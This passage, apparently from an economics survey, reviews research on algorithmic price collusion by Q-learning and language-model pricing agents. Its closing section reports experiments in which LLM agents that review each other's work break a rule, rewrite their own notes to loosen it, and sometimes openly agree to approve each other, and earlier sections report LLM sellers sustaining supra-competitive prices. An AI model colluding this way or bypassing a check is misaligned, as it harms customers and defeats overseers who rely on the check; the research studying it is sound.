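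This conflicts with the view of Harrington and of Calvano and colleagues that prices above the competitive level come either from reward and punishment or from a failure to optimise. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases. Hartline (2026) replies in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* that the outcome is non-competitive but not collusive, because collusion requires both parties to be complicit. The learner only finds the best price when demand stays the same from round to round, as any good pricing algorithm must, and it cannot detect that a rival has shaped that demand. If its behaviour counted as collusion, a firm would have no reasonable way to avoid colluding.

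Hartline seems right about the learner, and this matters for liability because it would be odd to punish a firm for responding sensibly to the demand it faces. But customers pay 0.74 under either description, and banning threats in pricing software would not help them. Hartline agrees that the second seller's conduct needs regulating, but he thinks a regulator may be unable to distinguish a seller that manipulates the market in this way from one that sets its prices naively, without trying to optimise them. He concludes that keeping prices competitive would require regulating both kinds of seller.

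## Pricing algorithms that look ahead, and whether firms would choose them

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward), lets a program look beyond the current round and learn from experience that a price war lowers its profits, without being told it has a rival. Much of the simulated collusion in the economics literature comes from programs that use Q-learning. Researchers disagree about whether these programs learn to punish each other, whether they would keep colluding outside the simulation in which they trained, and whether a firm would have any reason to deploy one.

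### How a Q-learner sets its price

A Q-learner keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,p)$ for every situation $s$ and every price $p$. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging $p$ now and the best available price in every later round. In most pricing experiments the situation, or state, is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round. With 15 prices each, there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. When the seller charges $p$ in state $s$, earns $\pi$ and arrives in state $s'$, it changes that one entry:

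$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the new experience, and $\delta$ is the discount factor.

Suppose that both sellers in the test market charge the monopoly price of 1.925 and that $\delta=0.95$. Charging that price forever is worth $0.3375/0.05=6.75$ to each seller. One seller's table has the correct value of 6.75 for keeping the monopoly price but 6.76 for undercutting to 1.662, so the seller undercuts and earns 0.412. Its rival responds with a price war, in which both charge the Nash price for two rounds and then return to the monopoly price. If the seller's table already has the correct value for this sequence, its best entry in the new state is 6.527, and the bracket in the formula comes to $0.412+0.95\times 6.527=6.61$. With $\alpha=0.15$, the entry for undercutting falls from 6.76 to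 6.74, and the seller prefers the monopoly price again.

A seller that always chose the price with the highest entry would never correct its estimates for the other prices. It therefore explores by picking a price at random in round $t$ with probability $\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$. With a typical value of $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, it picks at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 2 percent of the time after a million. In total it makes about 250,000 random choices, or 74 per entry if spread evenly.

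Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy for a single learner in a fixed environment if the learner tries every price in every state infinitely often, gradually stops exploring, and shrinks its learning rate at a suitable pace. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) sets out these conditions. The pricing experiments break most of them because the agents make only finitely many random choices, the learning rate stays constant, and the environment includes a rival that is also learning. There is no general theorem about where two such agents will end up, so the evidence comes from simulation.

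### High prices between agents that train together

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learners in the standard test market with 15 prices, a one-round memory and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied the learning and exploration rates widely, and ended each run when neither agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. That took around 1.5 million rounds, according to *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026). The average collusion index was roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the learning and exploration rates.

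Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, repeated the experiment with 20 prices and several levels of cost, and got indices between 0.70 and 0.87. They warn that the result is less impressive when costs are low, because nearly every price on their grid is then above the Nash price and even random pricing earns more than the Nash profit. When costs are high, random pricing earns less than the Nash profit, but the agents still reached high indices.

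Calvano and colleagues tested whether punishment supported the high prices. After learning had finished, they forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, then let both agents follow their learned strategies. The other agent cut its price as well. Prices stayed low for several rounds and then gradually climbed back to their earlier level. Eschenbaum and colleagues saw the same pattern on average. This looks much like the temporary punishment economists use to explain cartels, although nobody programmed it in.

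*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2021) studied sellers that take turns setting prices. Each chooses its price knowing that its rival's price will stay fixed until the rival's next turn, and the cheaper seller serves all the customers. When few prices were available, Klein's agents often settled on a shared price above the competitive level. With a finer price grid, they increasingly fell into Edgeworth cycles, in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until the price is low, then one raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. Average profits over a cycle can still be well above the competitive level.

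In both experiments, the two agents used the same algorithm and settings, trained against each other, and reduced their exploration on the same schedule. The critics mostly object to these shared features.

### Learned punishment or learning error

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, attribute the high prices to too little exploration. An agent may keep its price high because it stopped experimenting before learning how profitable undercutting is. Lambin, in *Less than Meets the Eye*, adds that the agents experiment at the same time, which can correlate their errors.

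Correlated errors can raise prices even when punishment is impossible. Suppose each bookseller chooses between the high and low price using a Q-learner with no memory, no concern for later rounds and a learning rate of 0.1. Both currently charge the low price, and both tables have 2.6 for the low price and 2.5 for the high one. Each seller earns 2 per round, so the low entry falls to 2.54 and then to 2.49. The high entry stays at 2.5 because neither seller is using that price. Both therefore switch to the high price in the same round, earn 3, and raise the high entry to 2.55. Eventually one of them experiments with the low price and earns 4, and the cycle begins again.

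Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza (2023) analysed this process in *Adaptive Algorithms and Collusion via Coupling*. The process occurs only when an algorithm explores little and updates only its estimate for the price it just charged. Multiplicative weights would not be vulnerable in the same way, because it updates its estimates for all prices in every round, so none goes out of date.

The process also requires the sellers to change their prices at the same moment. If one bookseller switches to the high price while the other's price is still low, it earns 1, its high entry falls to 2.35, and it goes back to the low price. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this by letting sellers update at random times. When one seller updates, the other also updates with probability $q$. With $q=0$, agents without memory priced about as competitively as in the one-round Nash equilibrium. In a further run,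 they let two memoryless agents cooperate through 100,000 simultaneous updates and then switched to separate ones. The agents soon charged low prices most of the time.

Agents with memory behaved differently, and their behaviour depended heavily on what they could see. Agents that saw the rival's current price kept a very high collusion index even at $q=0$, and they responded to forced price cuts with a recognisable pattern of punishment and recovery. Agents that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update hardly colluded at low values of $q$, with indices barely above those of agents that play at random. Correlated errors therefore seem a good explanation of high prices between memoryless agents, but a poor one for agents that can see each other's current price. Conjeaud and colleagues ran only ten pairs for each setting with memory, so the exact levels are uncertain.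 They take the result as an argument against rules such as Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme, which makes petrol stations change their prices simultaneously once a day.

Computing the best reply to an agent's opponent shows whether the agent has missed a better price. Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs and calculated what an opponent with complete knowledge would do against each. They call some policies robustly colluding because a best-replying opponent keeps its price high and both sides do well. Ignorance of a better price cannot explain high prices in those cases. Other policies colluded successfully with their training partners but would lose heavily to a best-replying opponent. The exploration critique is right about those policies, since their training partners could have earned more and evidently never found out how.

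Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats (ones that the punisher would want to carry out) among their trained pairs. So the agents learn to deter price cuts by reacting to them, but they do not learn the complete equilibrium strategies of repeated-game theory.

Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin (2024) found in *On Algorithmic Collusion and Reward-Punishment Schemes* that Q-learners cut their prices after a rival raised its price as well as after a rival cut it, even when the agents had learned prices below the competitive level. A cartel has no reason to punish a member for raising its price. The price war after a forced cut may therefore be a reaction to being pushed unexpectedly into a state that the agents rarely visit, rather than punishment.

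Banerjee (2026) offers a partial reply in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*. His agents use a neural network instead of a table and see a summary of the last eight rounds, which gives each seller's price level, the direction the rival's price has been moving, and for how long. In the standard test market, 100 pairs of these agents reached an average price of 1.646, which is 38 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. If both sellers charged that price steadily, the profit index would be about 0.57. The agent lowered its price by about 0.7 of a grid step when the rival cut its price by two steps and held it there for five rounds, and raised its price by about 1.3 steps when the rival raised its price by two.

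The agents' six possible moves were defined relative to the rival's current price, such as matching it, undercutting it or going one step above it. An agent limited to such moves will tend to follow its rival in both directions, so the asymmetry that Banerjee reports may be partly due to this restriction. His other test is more persuasive. He added an order book, which collects commitments from buyers and reserves them for a time to a seller that undercuts deeply enough. The agents could not see the order book, but a seller that used it lost less in the subsequent price war. The average price fell from 11.75 percent above the Nash price to 6.23 percent above it. Forced price cuts that were unprofitable without the order book became profitable with it, mainly because the punishment reduced the seller's profit by less. Learned avoidance of retaliation had therefore been sustaining a good part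 of the markup.

### Agents that meet new partners

Competing firms would not normally train their agents together, and training in the market would be slow. Luo and colleagues note that Amazon's pricing tool updates prices every 15 minutes. At that rate, 1.5 million rounds would take about 43 years. A firm would more plausibly train its agent in a simulation and then release it against an agent that another firm trained separately.

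Eschenbaum and colleagues simulated this by training many pairs, then matching each agent with one from another pair and holding their policies fixed. All the agents had trained in the same market with the same algorithm and settings, and only the random numbers used in training differed. Collusion disappeared after the rematching. Average profits were at the Nash level in the first 1,000 rounds and were still there after the new pairs had settled down. When the new partner also had a different cost from the old one, the index dropped by 72 percent on average, and much of the remaining gain went to the seller with the lower cost.

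The agents had fitted their policies too closely to their partners. With 20 prices, a policy specifies a price for each of 400 states, but a settled pair normally visits only one or a few of them. The prices for the other states depend on accidents of training. Eschenbaum and colleagues show two pairs that settled on the same high price but punished the same forced price cut in different ways. Such policies work as a pair, and an agent from one pair cannot follow the signals of an agent from the other.

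This result is not conclusive, because real firms would probably let their agents keep learning. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the agents keep updating their tables without new exploration, profits started somewhat above the Nash level, and collusion eventually returned to a fairly high level. Luo and colleagues estimate that recovery took roughly 40,000 rounds in earlier rematching experiments. That is about 14 months at one update every 15 minutes, but only 40 days for a seller that updates 1,000 times a day. *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, 2023) cites evidence that algorithms on Amazon change prices hundreds to thousands of times a day. Demand and costs would also have to stay reasonably stable during the recovery, which is more plausible over 40 days than over 14 months.

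Eschenbaum and colleagues also tested agents that could see only their own last price. With less to react to, the agents learned simpler policies, which in markets with higher costs could carry high prices over to new partners. Such an agent cannot punish a rival because it does not know what the rival charged, so its high prices would not count as collusion under the reward-and-punishment definition that Harrington and Calvano and colleagues use. A rival that worked out the pattern could also safely undercut it. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should look for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms, for example through a shared industry understanding of how to set them up.

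### Which algorithm would a firm choose?

If similar designs make collusion easier, it matters whether firms would choose them independently. Researchers study this as an algorithm-choice game, in which each firm first picks an algorithm and the algorithms then compete in the market.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025), each firm chooses a Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, with ten possible values for each. The sellers set whole-number prices from 0 to 6, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller serves the whole market, which buys 6 units minus the lower price. If both charge 3, they share the monopoly profit and earn 4.5 each. If both charge 1, the competitive level, they earn 2.5 each. A firm's payoff in the algorithm-choice game is its average profit over 40,000 rounds, so profit it forgoes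 while its agent learns counts against it. Carissimo and colleagues simulated all one million combinations of the two firms' choices 40 times each.

In the only equilibrium found, both firms choose a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22, and an exploration rate of 0.278 that never declines. The agents keep experimenting with prices in more than a quarter of rounds, and average profits are only slightly above the competitive level.

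The discount factor helps explain the low prices. The firms care equally about all 40,000 rounds, yet they choose agents that value a profit two rounds away at about 5 percent of the same profit now. Even the threat of a permanent return to a price of 1 would not deter such an agent from undercutting. From a shared price of 2, a seller earns 4 by staying and 5 by undercutting, so the threat deters undercutting only if the discount factor is at least $(5-4)/(5-2.5)=0.4$. From a shared price of 3, it would have to be at least 0.64. In this respect, the firms choose agents close to the short-sighted, domination-avoiding learners described earlier.

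Carissimo and colleagues also conclude that decaying exploration is not a best response, and that the high prices in Calvano's and Klein's experiments could therefore arise only if the designers coordinated their settings. They call this algorithm orchestration and argue that the law should treat it as explicit collusion. The simulations do not firmly support the conclusion, because the menu contained only fixed exploration rates and so no decaying schedule competed against a fixed one. An agent with the slow schedule of $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$ would surely do badly, because it would still choose at random 85 percent of the time at the end of the 40,000 rounds. But a firm might do well with a schedule that declined much faster.

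Luo and colleagues give firms different options and reach a very different result. Each firm chooses a type of pretrained policy and how fast it keeps learning after release. The types include policies that collude little, policies that collude but are open to exploitation, and policies that collude robustly. No agent played against the partner it had trained with. When both firms had a cost of 1, there was one equilibrium in which both chose exploitable but fast-learning policies, and the collusion index was about 0.7 after 10,000 rounds. In another, the firms randomised between those policies and slower-learning robust ones, and the index was about 0.5.

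| | Carissimo and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a firm chooses | Learning rate, exploration rate, discount factor | Type of pretrained policy, speed of further learning |
| Where the agent first learns | In the market | In free training before release |
| Rounds that count towards profit | 40,000, including all learning | 10,000, all after training |
| Demand | All customers buy from the cheaper seller | Logit demand |
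| Prices available | 7 | 15 |
| Equilibrium outcome | Slightly above competitive | Index of about 0.5 or 0.7 |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from whether firms bear the losses their agents make while learning. In Carissimo and colleagues' model, firms lose money whenever their agents experiment, and they cannot deploy an agent that already knows how to collude. Luo and colleagues give firms a supply of such agents at no cost. A calculation in Carissimo and colleagues' appendix supports this explanation. When they scored the same Q-learners only on their final policies, so that losses from experimenting did not count, the equilibrium moved to patient agents that experimented a great deal, with a discount factor of 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.44.

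Carissimo and colleagues overstate their case when they reply that judging only the final policies makes sense only if the agents train together, which itself requires coordination. A firm can train an agent against a copy of itself without contacting anybody, and Luo and colleagues' results show that such an agent may then learn to collude with an agent it did not train with. But the firm needs an accurate simulation of the market, including the rival's costs. Luo and colleagues gave their agents exactly the costs and product qualities that they would later face.

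Collusion also depended on assumptions that a firm could not easily check. When one seller had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, the lower-cost seller nearly always chose a policy that colluded little, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had reported a collusion index of about 0.76 in a market with a larger difference in costs, but their sellers could not choose their algorithm and both used the same settings. Luo and colleagues also varied the initial table entries, which act as a belief about how cooperative the rival will be. Pessimistic initial values led firms towards robust policies and lowered the collusion index.

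The same study also covers UCB ("upper confidence bound") agents. Each chooses the price with the highest sum of its average profit so far and a bonus for prices the agent has seldom tried. In equilibrium, these agents colluded more than the Q-learners. But when Luo and colleagues added a randomly initialised Q-learner to the menu, it became part of the equilibrium because it did well against most of the UCB agents. An equilibrium among one family of algorithms may therefore no longer hold once firms can choose from another.

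For language models, the menu had six combinations of a prompt and a record of earlier play, and the agents chose among four prices for 50 rounds. Two of the combinations were equilibria with profits close to the monopoly level. Both included a record of play against a partner that cooperated but responded to price cuts with cuts of its own. An agent with no such record and no strategic hint usually charged the competitive price unless the game began at a high price. This shows that collusive equilibria are possible among language-model agents, but with so few combinations and rounds, it is weak evidence of which prompts firms would actually write.

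Firms might also choose a fixed rule for reacting to the rival's price, which leaves nothing to learn in the market. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, the rules respond quickly, but firms can replace them only at random times. If there are two possible prices, the only equilibrium outcome for standard profit functions is that both sellers charge the monopoly price. With more prices, both sellers still expect to earn more than under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. If a rule matches price cuts at once, a seller that undercuts it has almost no time to profit. The mild result of Carissimo and colleagues therefore depends on the firms choosing among *learners*, and does not show that competition between designers keeps prices low in general.

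### One firm that steers its rival

All of these routes to high prices require suitable agents on both sides. Rocher and colleagues show that one firm can sometimes bring about high prices alone, provided that its rival uses a predictable program. They trained a Q-learner against a copy of itself and then froze its policy. The other seller, which they call the attacker, initially knew nothing about that policy. It varied its own price and recorded how the program responded to each pair of prices, until it had mapped every situation it could reach. It then used the map to find the sequence of prices that would earn it the most in the long run.

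This took at most 1,562 rounds against Calvano and colleagues' algorithm and 1,464 against Klein's. At one round every 15 minutes, 1,562 rounds take about 16 days, compared with decades for two Q-learners that learn from scratch.

The attacker could use its map in two ways:

| Rival's algorithm | Attacker maximises its own profit: attacker / rival | Attacker maximises joint profit: attacker / rival |
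|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues' | 0.363 / 0.229 | 0.255 / 0.255 |
| Klein's | 0.243 / 0 | 0.091 / 0.091 |

(Prices here run from 0 to 1 and production costs nothing, so the profits are not comparable with those in the test market. The two rows also use different demand.)

An attacker that takes as much profit as possible earns more at first, but a rival whose profits collapse will retrain its program or switch it off. When Rocher and colleagues let the rival retrain and the attacker repeat its attack several times, profits gradually declined. The attacker may therefore prefer to raise both firms' profits so that the rival's owner has no reason to intervene, a strategy Rocher and colleagues call adversarial collusion. They also extended the attack to markets with two frozen rivals, but the number of price combinations grows so quickly with each added rival that their method would become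 impractical with many more.

This weakens the claim that high prices need coordination between designers, and it makes the rematching experiments less reassuring. A steering firm does not need a rival with a matching policy, because it works out the rival's policy and adapts to it. The seller in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model could also raise prices on its own, but it drew its prices from a fixed distribution and faced a rival that was still learning, whereas Rocher and colleagues' attacker needs a rival that has stopped learning. Rocher and colleagues suggest that a firm could influence a learning rival by manipulating the prices it learns from, but they did not test this. If an agent keeps learning and chooses a quarter of its prices at random, as in Carissimo and colleagues' equilibrium, its policy would presumably be much harder to work out.

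Rocher and colleagues think steering may fall outside current competition law in the United States and the European Union, since the attacker sets its prices alone and the rival's owner doesn't agree to anything. They add that European law might treat steering as a concerted practice if the rival's owner became aware of the manipulation.

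## Language-model agents in repeated markets and joint tasks

Instead of training its own pricing agent, a firm can now write instructions for a general-purpose language model and let it set prices from the first day. This avoids the long training that makes Q-learners impractical. The model's weights don't change while it sets prices, so anything it learns about its rival has to be in the text it reads before each decision.

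### How the agents work

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) introduced a design in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that several later experiments copy. They have continued to extend it, most recently in August 2026. In each round, a program sends the model a new prompt that states the firm's goal in everyday language, its unit cost and a price ceiling. The prompt also lists both sellers' prices and the firm's own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, and includes two files of notes, called plans and insights, that the model wrote in the previous round. The model then explains its reasoning, rewrites the notes and sets a price.

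Each call to the model is a separate computation, so information passes from one call to the next only through the price record and the agent's notes. In a market with a single seller, the agent found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes intact, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased both notes files between rounds.

In the main experiment, two such agents competed in the standard test market for 300 rounds. They were not given the demand formula or told that their rival was also a program, and they could not exchange messages. Both agents used GPT-4, the only one of five candidate models that reliably found the monopoly price when it had no competitor.

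### Prices and the wording of the prompt

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent that its top priority was to maximise the firm's long-run profit. The first, which I will call the profit prompt, repeated this and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

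Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the Nash price of 1.473 under both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the collusion index was about 0.55. The profit prompt led to substantially higher prices, some above the monopoly price of 1.925, and profits close to the monopoly level. At one price change every 15 minutes, 300 rounds take about three days, compared with 43 years for the Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues trained.

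The undercutting prompt contains a fact about demand that the profit prompt leaves out, but this does not explain the gap, because agents with the profit prompt confirmed in all 20 trials that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Fish and colleagues also tried adding to the undercutting prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. A seller that discounts the future heavily enough should cut its price, but the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

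Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid, so competition should leave almost no profit. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments kept an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often kept 0.6 percent.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was still well above the competitive level at 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. But the average profit was 27.2 (in units where the Nash profit is 22.3 and the monopoly profit 33.75), which gives an index of only 0.43. If the two sellers had always charged equal prices between the Nash and monopoly prices, the average profit at an average price of 1.79 would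 have been at least 30. In some runs, therefore, they must have charged more than the monopoly price or charged different prices from each other.

Other models have given weaker results. Garra ran the same design with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the prompt's wording had the same effect, but prices were lower. With the profit prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 percent above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the Nash level. The consultancy Keystone found no sustained collusion between two sellers using GPT-4o or o3-mini, and prices eventually settled at the Nash level. Keystone says the main differences from the original experiment were its newer models and longer runs. Given the GPT-5.2 result, the newer models are unlikely to explain the different outcome, but that experiment also stopped after 300 rounds, so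 it does not show whether high prices would last much longer.

### Fear of price wars

The agents' plans may help explain why prices stay high. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. Because a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, Fish and colleagues tested whether the text had any effect.

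Researchers returned a finished run to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Erasing the insights could itself have changed the price, but prices fell by 0.038 when the replacement sentences were about undercutting, so the content of the notes does affect the price. The effect is small, since the average price under the undercutting prompt was 0.22 above the Nash price, but a single sentence in one round may understate the effect of a whole record of cautious notes.

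There is less evidence that the agents punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous round. With the profit prompt, a 10-cent cut by the rival was followed by a cut of about 1 cent, and the estimates imply that the response would grow to about 2 cents if the rival kept its price down. With the undercutting prompt, the immediate response was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues interpret this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment.

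Such a response would be far too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one permanently cuts its price to 1.66. By these estimates, its rival would cut only to about 1.87, and the seller that cut first would earn about 0.39 per round instead of 0.34. The estimates average over all price movements in rounds 101 to 300, so a large and sudden cut might provoke a stronger reaction. If not, the agents hold back from undercutting because they expect a price war that their rival would not start. This would not be collusion under the reward-and-punishment definition, and a rival that experimented more boldly could exploit the agents' restraint.

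### Sellers with different aims or information

In the pricing runs described so far, both sellers used the same model and prompt. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the Nash price. The seller with the profit prompt charged more than its rival and earned less.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the differences between sellers more systematically, mainly with the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. They began with two predictions from the theory of repeated games, that collusion should weaken if one seller is short-sighted or if it cannot reliably detect price cuts because it cannot see its rival's past prices. They set an agent's patience by telling it in the prompt how far ahead to maximise profit.

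| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner with a frozen policy | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Larger and smaller versions of the model, both patient | 21% |
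| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Both predictions held, although neither difference brought prices all the way down. Pairing a language model with a Q-learner disrupted coordination more than pairing models of different sizes, and the two did not settle into sustained collusion within 1,000 rounds. A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, though they took much longer to coordinate than two equal models.

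The rise to 36 percent with three sellers is surprising because economists expect collusion to become harder as sellers are added, but it could occur even if three agents collude no more strongly than two. In the standard test market, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the Nash price with two sellers and 46 percent above it with three, so the same degree of collusion produces a larger percentage. This cannot explain the drop with four and five sellers, because the gap between the monopoly and Nash prices keeps widening.

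Keppo and colleagues found that patience mattered a great deal, whereas in Fish and colleagues' experiment the instruction to prefer earlier profit made no difference. The results may differ because the instructions were not equally definite. Maximising profit over a stated period is a clear objective, but an agent given a general preference for earlier profit is not told how much later profit to give up.

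### Sellers that use different models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) kept the instructions the same and changed the model. The sellers competed for 200 rounds in a four-seller version of the standard test market, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were low-cost versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each seller saw the last 20 rounds and its own short plan and insight, and could not send messages. Lee ran eleven market compositions 20 times each. Four used a single model, six had two sellers on each of two models, and one used all four models.

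In markets where all sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the gap between Nash and monopoly profits, Gemini sellers 72 percent and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. This looks more like incompetence than collusion, because the very high prices customers paid did not benefit the sellers.

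In these results, the effect of adding sellers also depends heavily on the model. Keppo and colleagues' four patient agents raised prices by only 11 percent, while Lee's four Claude agents raised profits most of the way to the monopoly level.

Taken together, the mixed markets were neither more nor less collusive than the same-model ones. What mattered was which models were present:

- Gemini opened with the highest prices and settled highest. Markets that included it tended to be more collusive than the same-model markets of their members would suggest.
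- Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down, so markets that included it tended to be less collusive than expected.
- Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling.
- The market with all four models was the only mixed one that was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market.

An earlier experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, *Institutional AI* (2026), is consistent with this result. According to Lee, it found broadly similar levels of collusion in same-model and mixed pairs of sellers that chose quantities.

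The seller that raised the price did not profit most from it. Within mixed markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Gemini's rivals priced a few cents below it, and once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only about one time in five. Pricing a few cents lower can raise a seller's profit above its rivals'. If two sellers charge 2.05 and two charge 2.00, the test market's formula gives the cheaper sellers a profit of 0.216 each and the others 0.185. Economists call this pattern in human markets price leadership, where the leader supports the high price by giving up sales to the followers.

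A firm whose rivals use Gemini would therefore seem to do better with DeepSeek than with Gemini, but if every firm chose DeepSeek, most of the collusive profit would disappear. Lee's experiment cannot show whether firms would all end up choosing DeepSeek, because none of its eleven compositions has three firms using one model and the fourth using another, which is the market that results when one firm abandons a model all four use. A liability rule aimed at whoever raised the price would fall on one of the firms that gained least.

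### When agents can send messages

All of these sellers could signal only through their prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. In one version, the agents could message each other privately. They began to collude almost immediately. One agent warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

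In another version, Anthropic removed all direct communication, and the agents used a public price board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone do not establish it, because competing sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price. The evidence would have to be how far the matched price was above the competitive one.

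Messages also allowed agents to collude in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models run competing vending businesses. Fish and colleagues cite the result as a sign that collusion could be more pronounced outside their experiment, where agents could communicate only through prices. Messages do make enforcement easier, though, because an explicit agreement on minimum prices leaves the kind of record that courts look for, unlike matching prices on a public board.

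Agents built on the same model can also coordinate without messages, because they tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of shared software work the same name. But this similarity does not always help them collude. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could communicate, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's payoff. Anthropic expects less uniformity in practice, because agents will work from different information and many will use other companies' models.

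### From simulated markets to real ones

Keppo and colleagues rely on experiments because firms have only recently begun using language models to set prices, so public data is scarce. The experiments show how particular models behave with particular prompts in a small, stable market. As in the Q-learning experiments, the design builds in most of the conditions that favour a cartel, and no manager overrides the agent after a bad week.

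The sellers also have little control over how their agents work. A real firm could try several prompts and models and keep the most profitable, and might well replace an agent that kept raising its price first and losing sales to rivals. Further runs cannot establish how often firms would choose something like the profit prompt, because that depends on the firms.

Fish and colleagues also suggest that models may learn collusive pricing from published work on antitrust. The simulated market, with two symmetric sellers and a constant unit cost, is a textbook example, so an agent in it may be reproducing textbook accounts of price wars. It might do so less readily with thousands of products, seasonal demand and incomplete data. But a merchant could easily miss collusive pricing when it did arise. When asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion, GPT-4 replied that it would not.

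The simulations also do not provide a way to recognise collusion in real markets. To calculate the collusion index there, an outsider must first estimate demand and costs, and errors in those estimates could easily be as large as the markups.

### Agents that approve each other's work

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) study collusion in which agents break a rule instead of raising prices. Two agents check each other's work over ten episodes. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe this game and reanalyse its published records.

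In each episode, both agents complete a task, exchange messages and then accept or reject the other's work. A rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete work log. The logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so they must reject to follow the rule. But the pair earns 10 points for each verdict that correctly judges the work, even if the verdict breaks the rule. If the work is correct with probability $p$, accepting without the log earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, so agents that are better at their tasks gain more by breaking the rule. With $p=0.87$, roughly the success rate of the model that Luo, Fu and colleagues studied, accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3.

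Both agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once in 93.6 percent of runs across ten models. On a subset of ten task sequences, the share of episodes in which both did so ranged from 14 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It was 82 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest task success. The behaviour emerged after the first episode. An agent typically began by rejecting, learned from the feedback that its verdict had been wrong, and wrote itself a note that loosened the rule. Among agents based on Qwen3.6 that were still rejecting, 64 percent accepted in the next episode after writing such a note, compared with 11 percent after other notes. Some pairs also agreed openly in their messages to accept each other's work.

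The incentives here are quite different from those in a price cartel, where each seller gains by cheating on the others and the group needs some way to prevent it. In this game, each verdict earns its points independently of the other, so an agent maximises its reward by accepting whatever its partner does. Two agents can therefore approve each other's work without coordinating. When they have no explicit agreement, "collusion" may be too strong a word, but the failure is just as serious for anyone who relies on the check.

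### What ends the mutual approval

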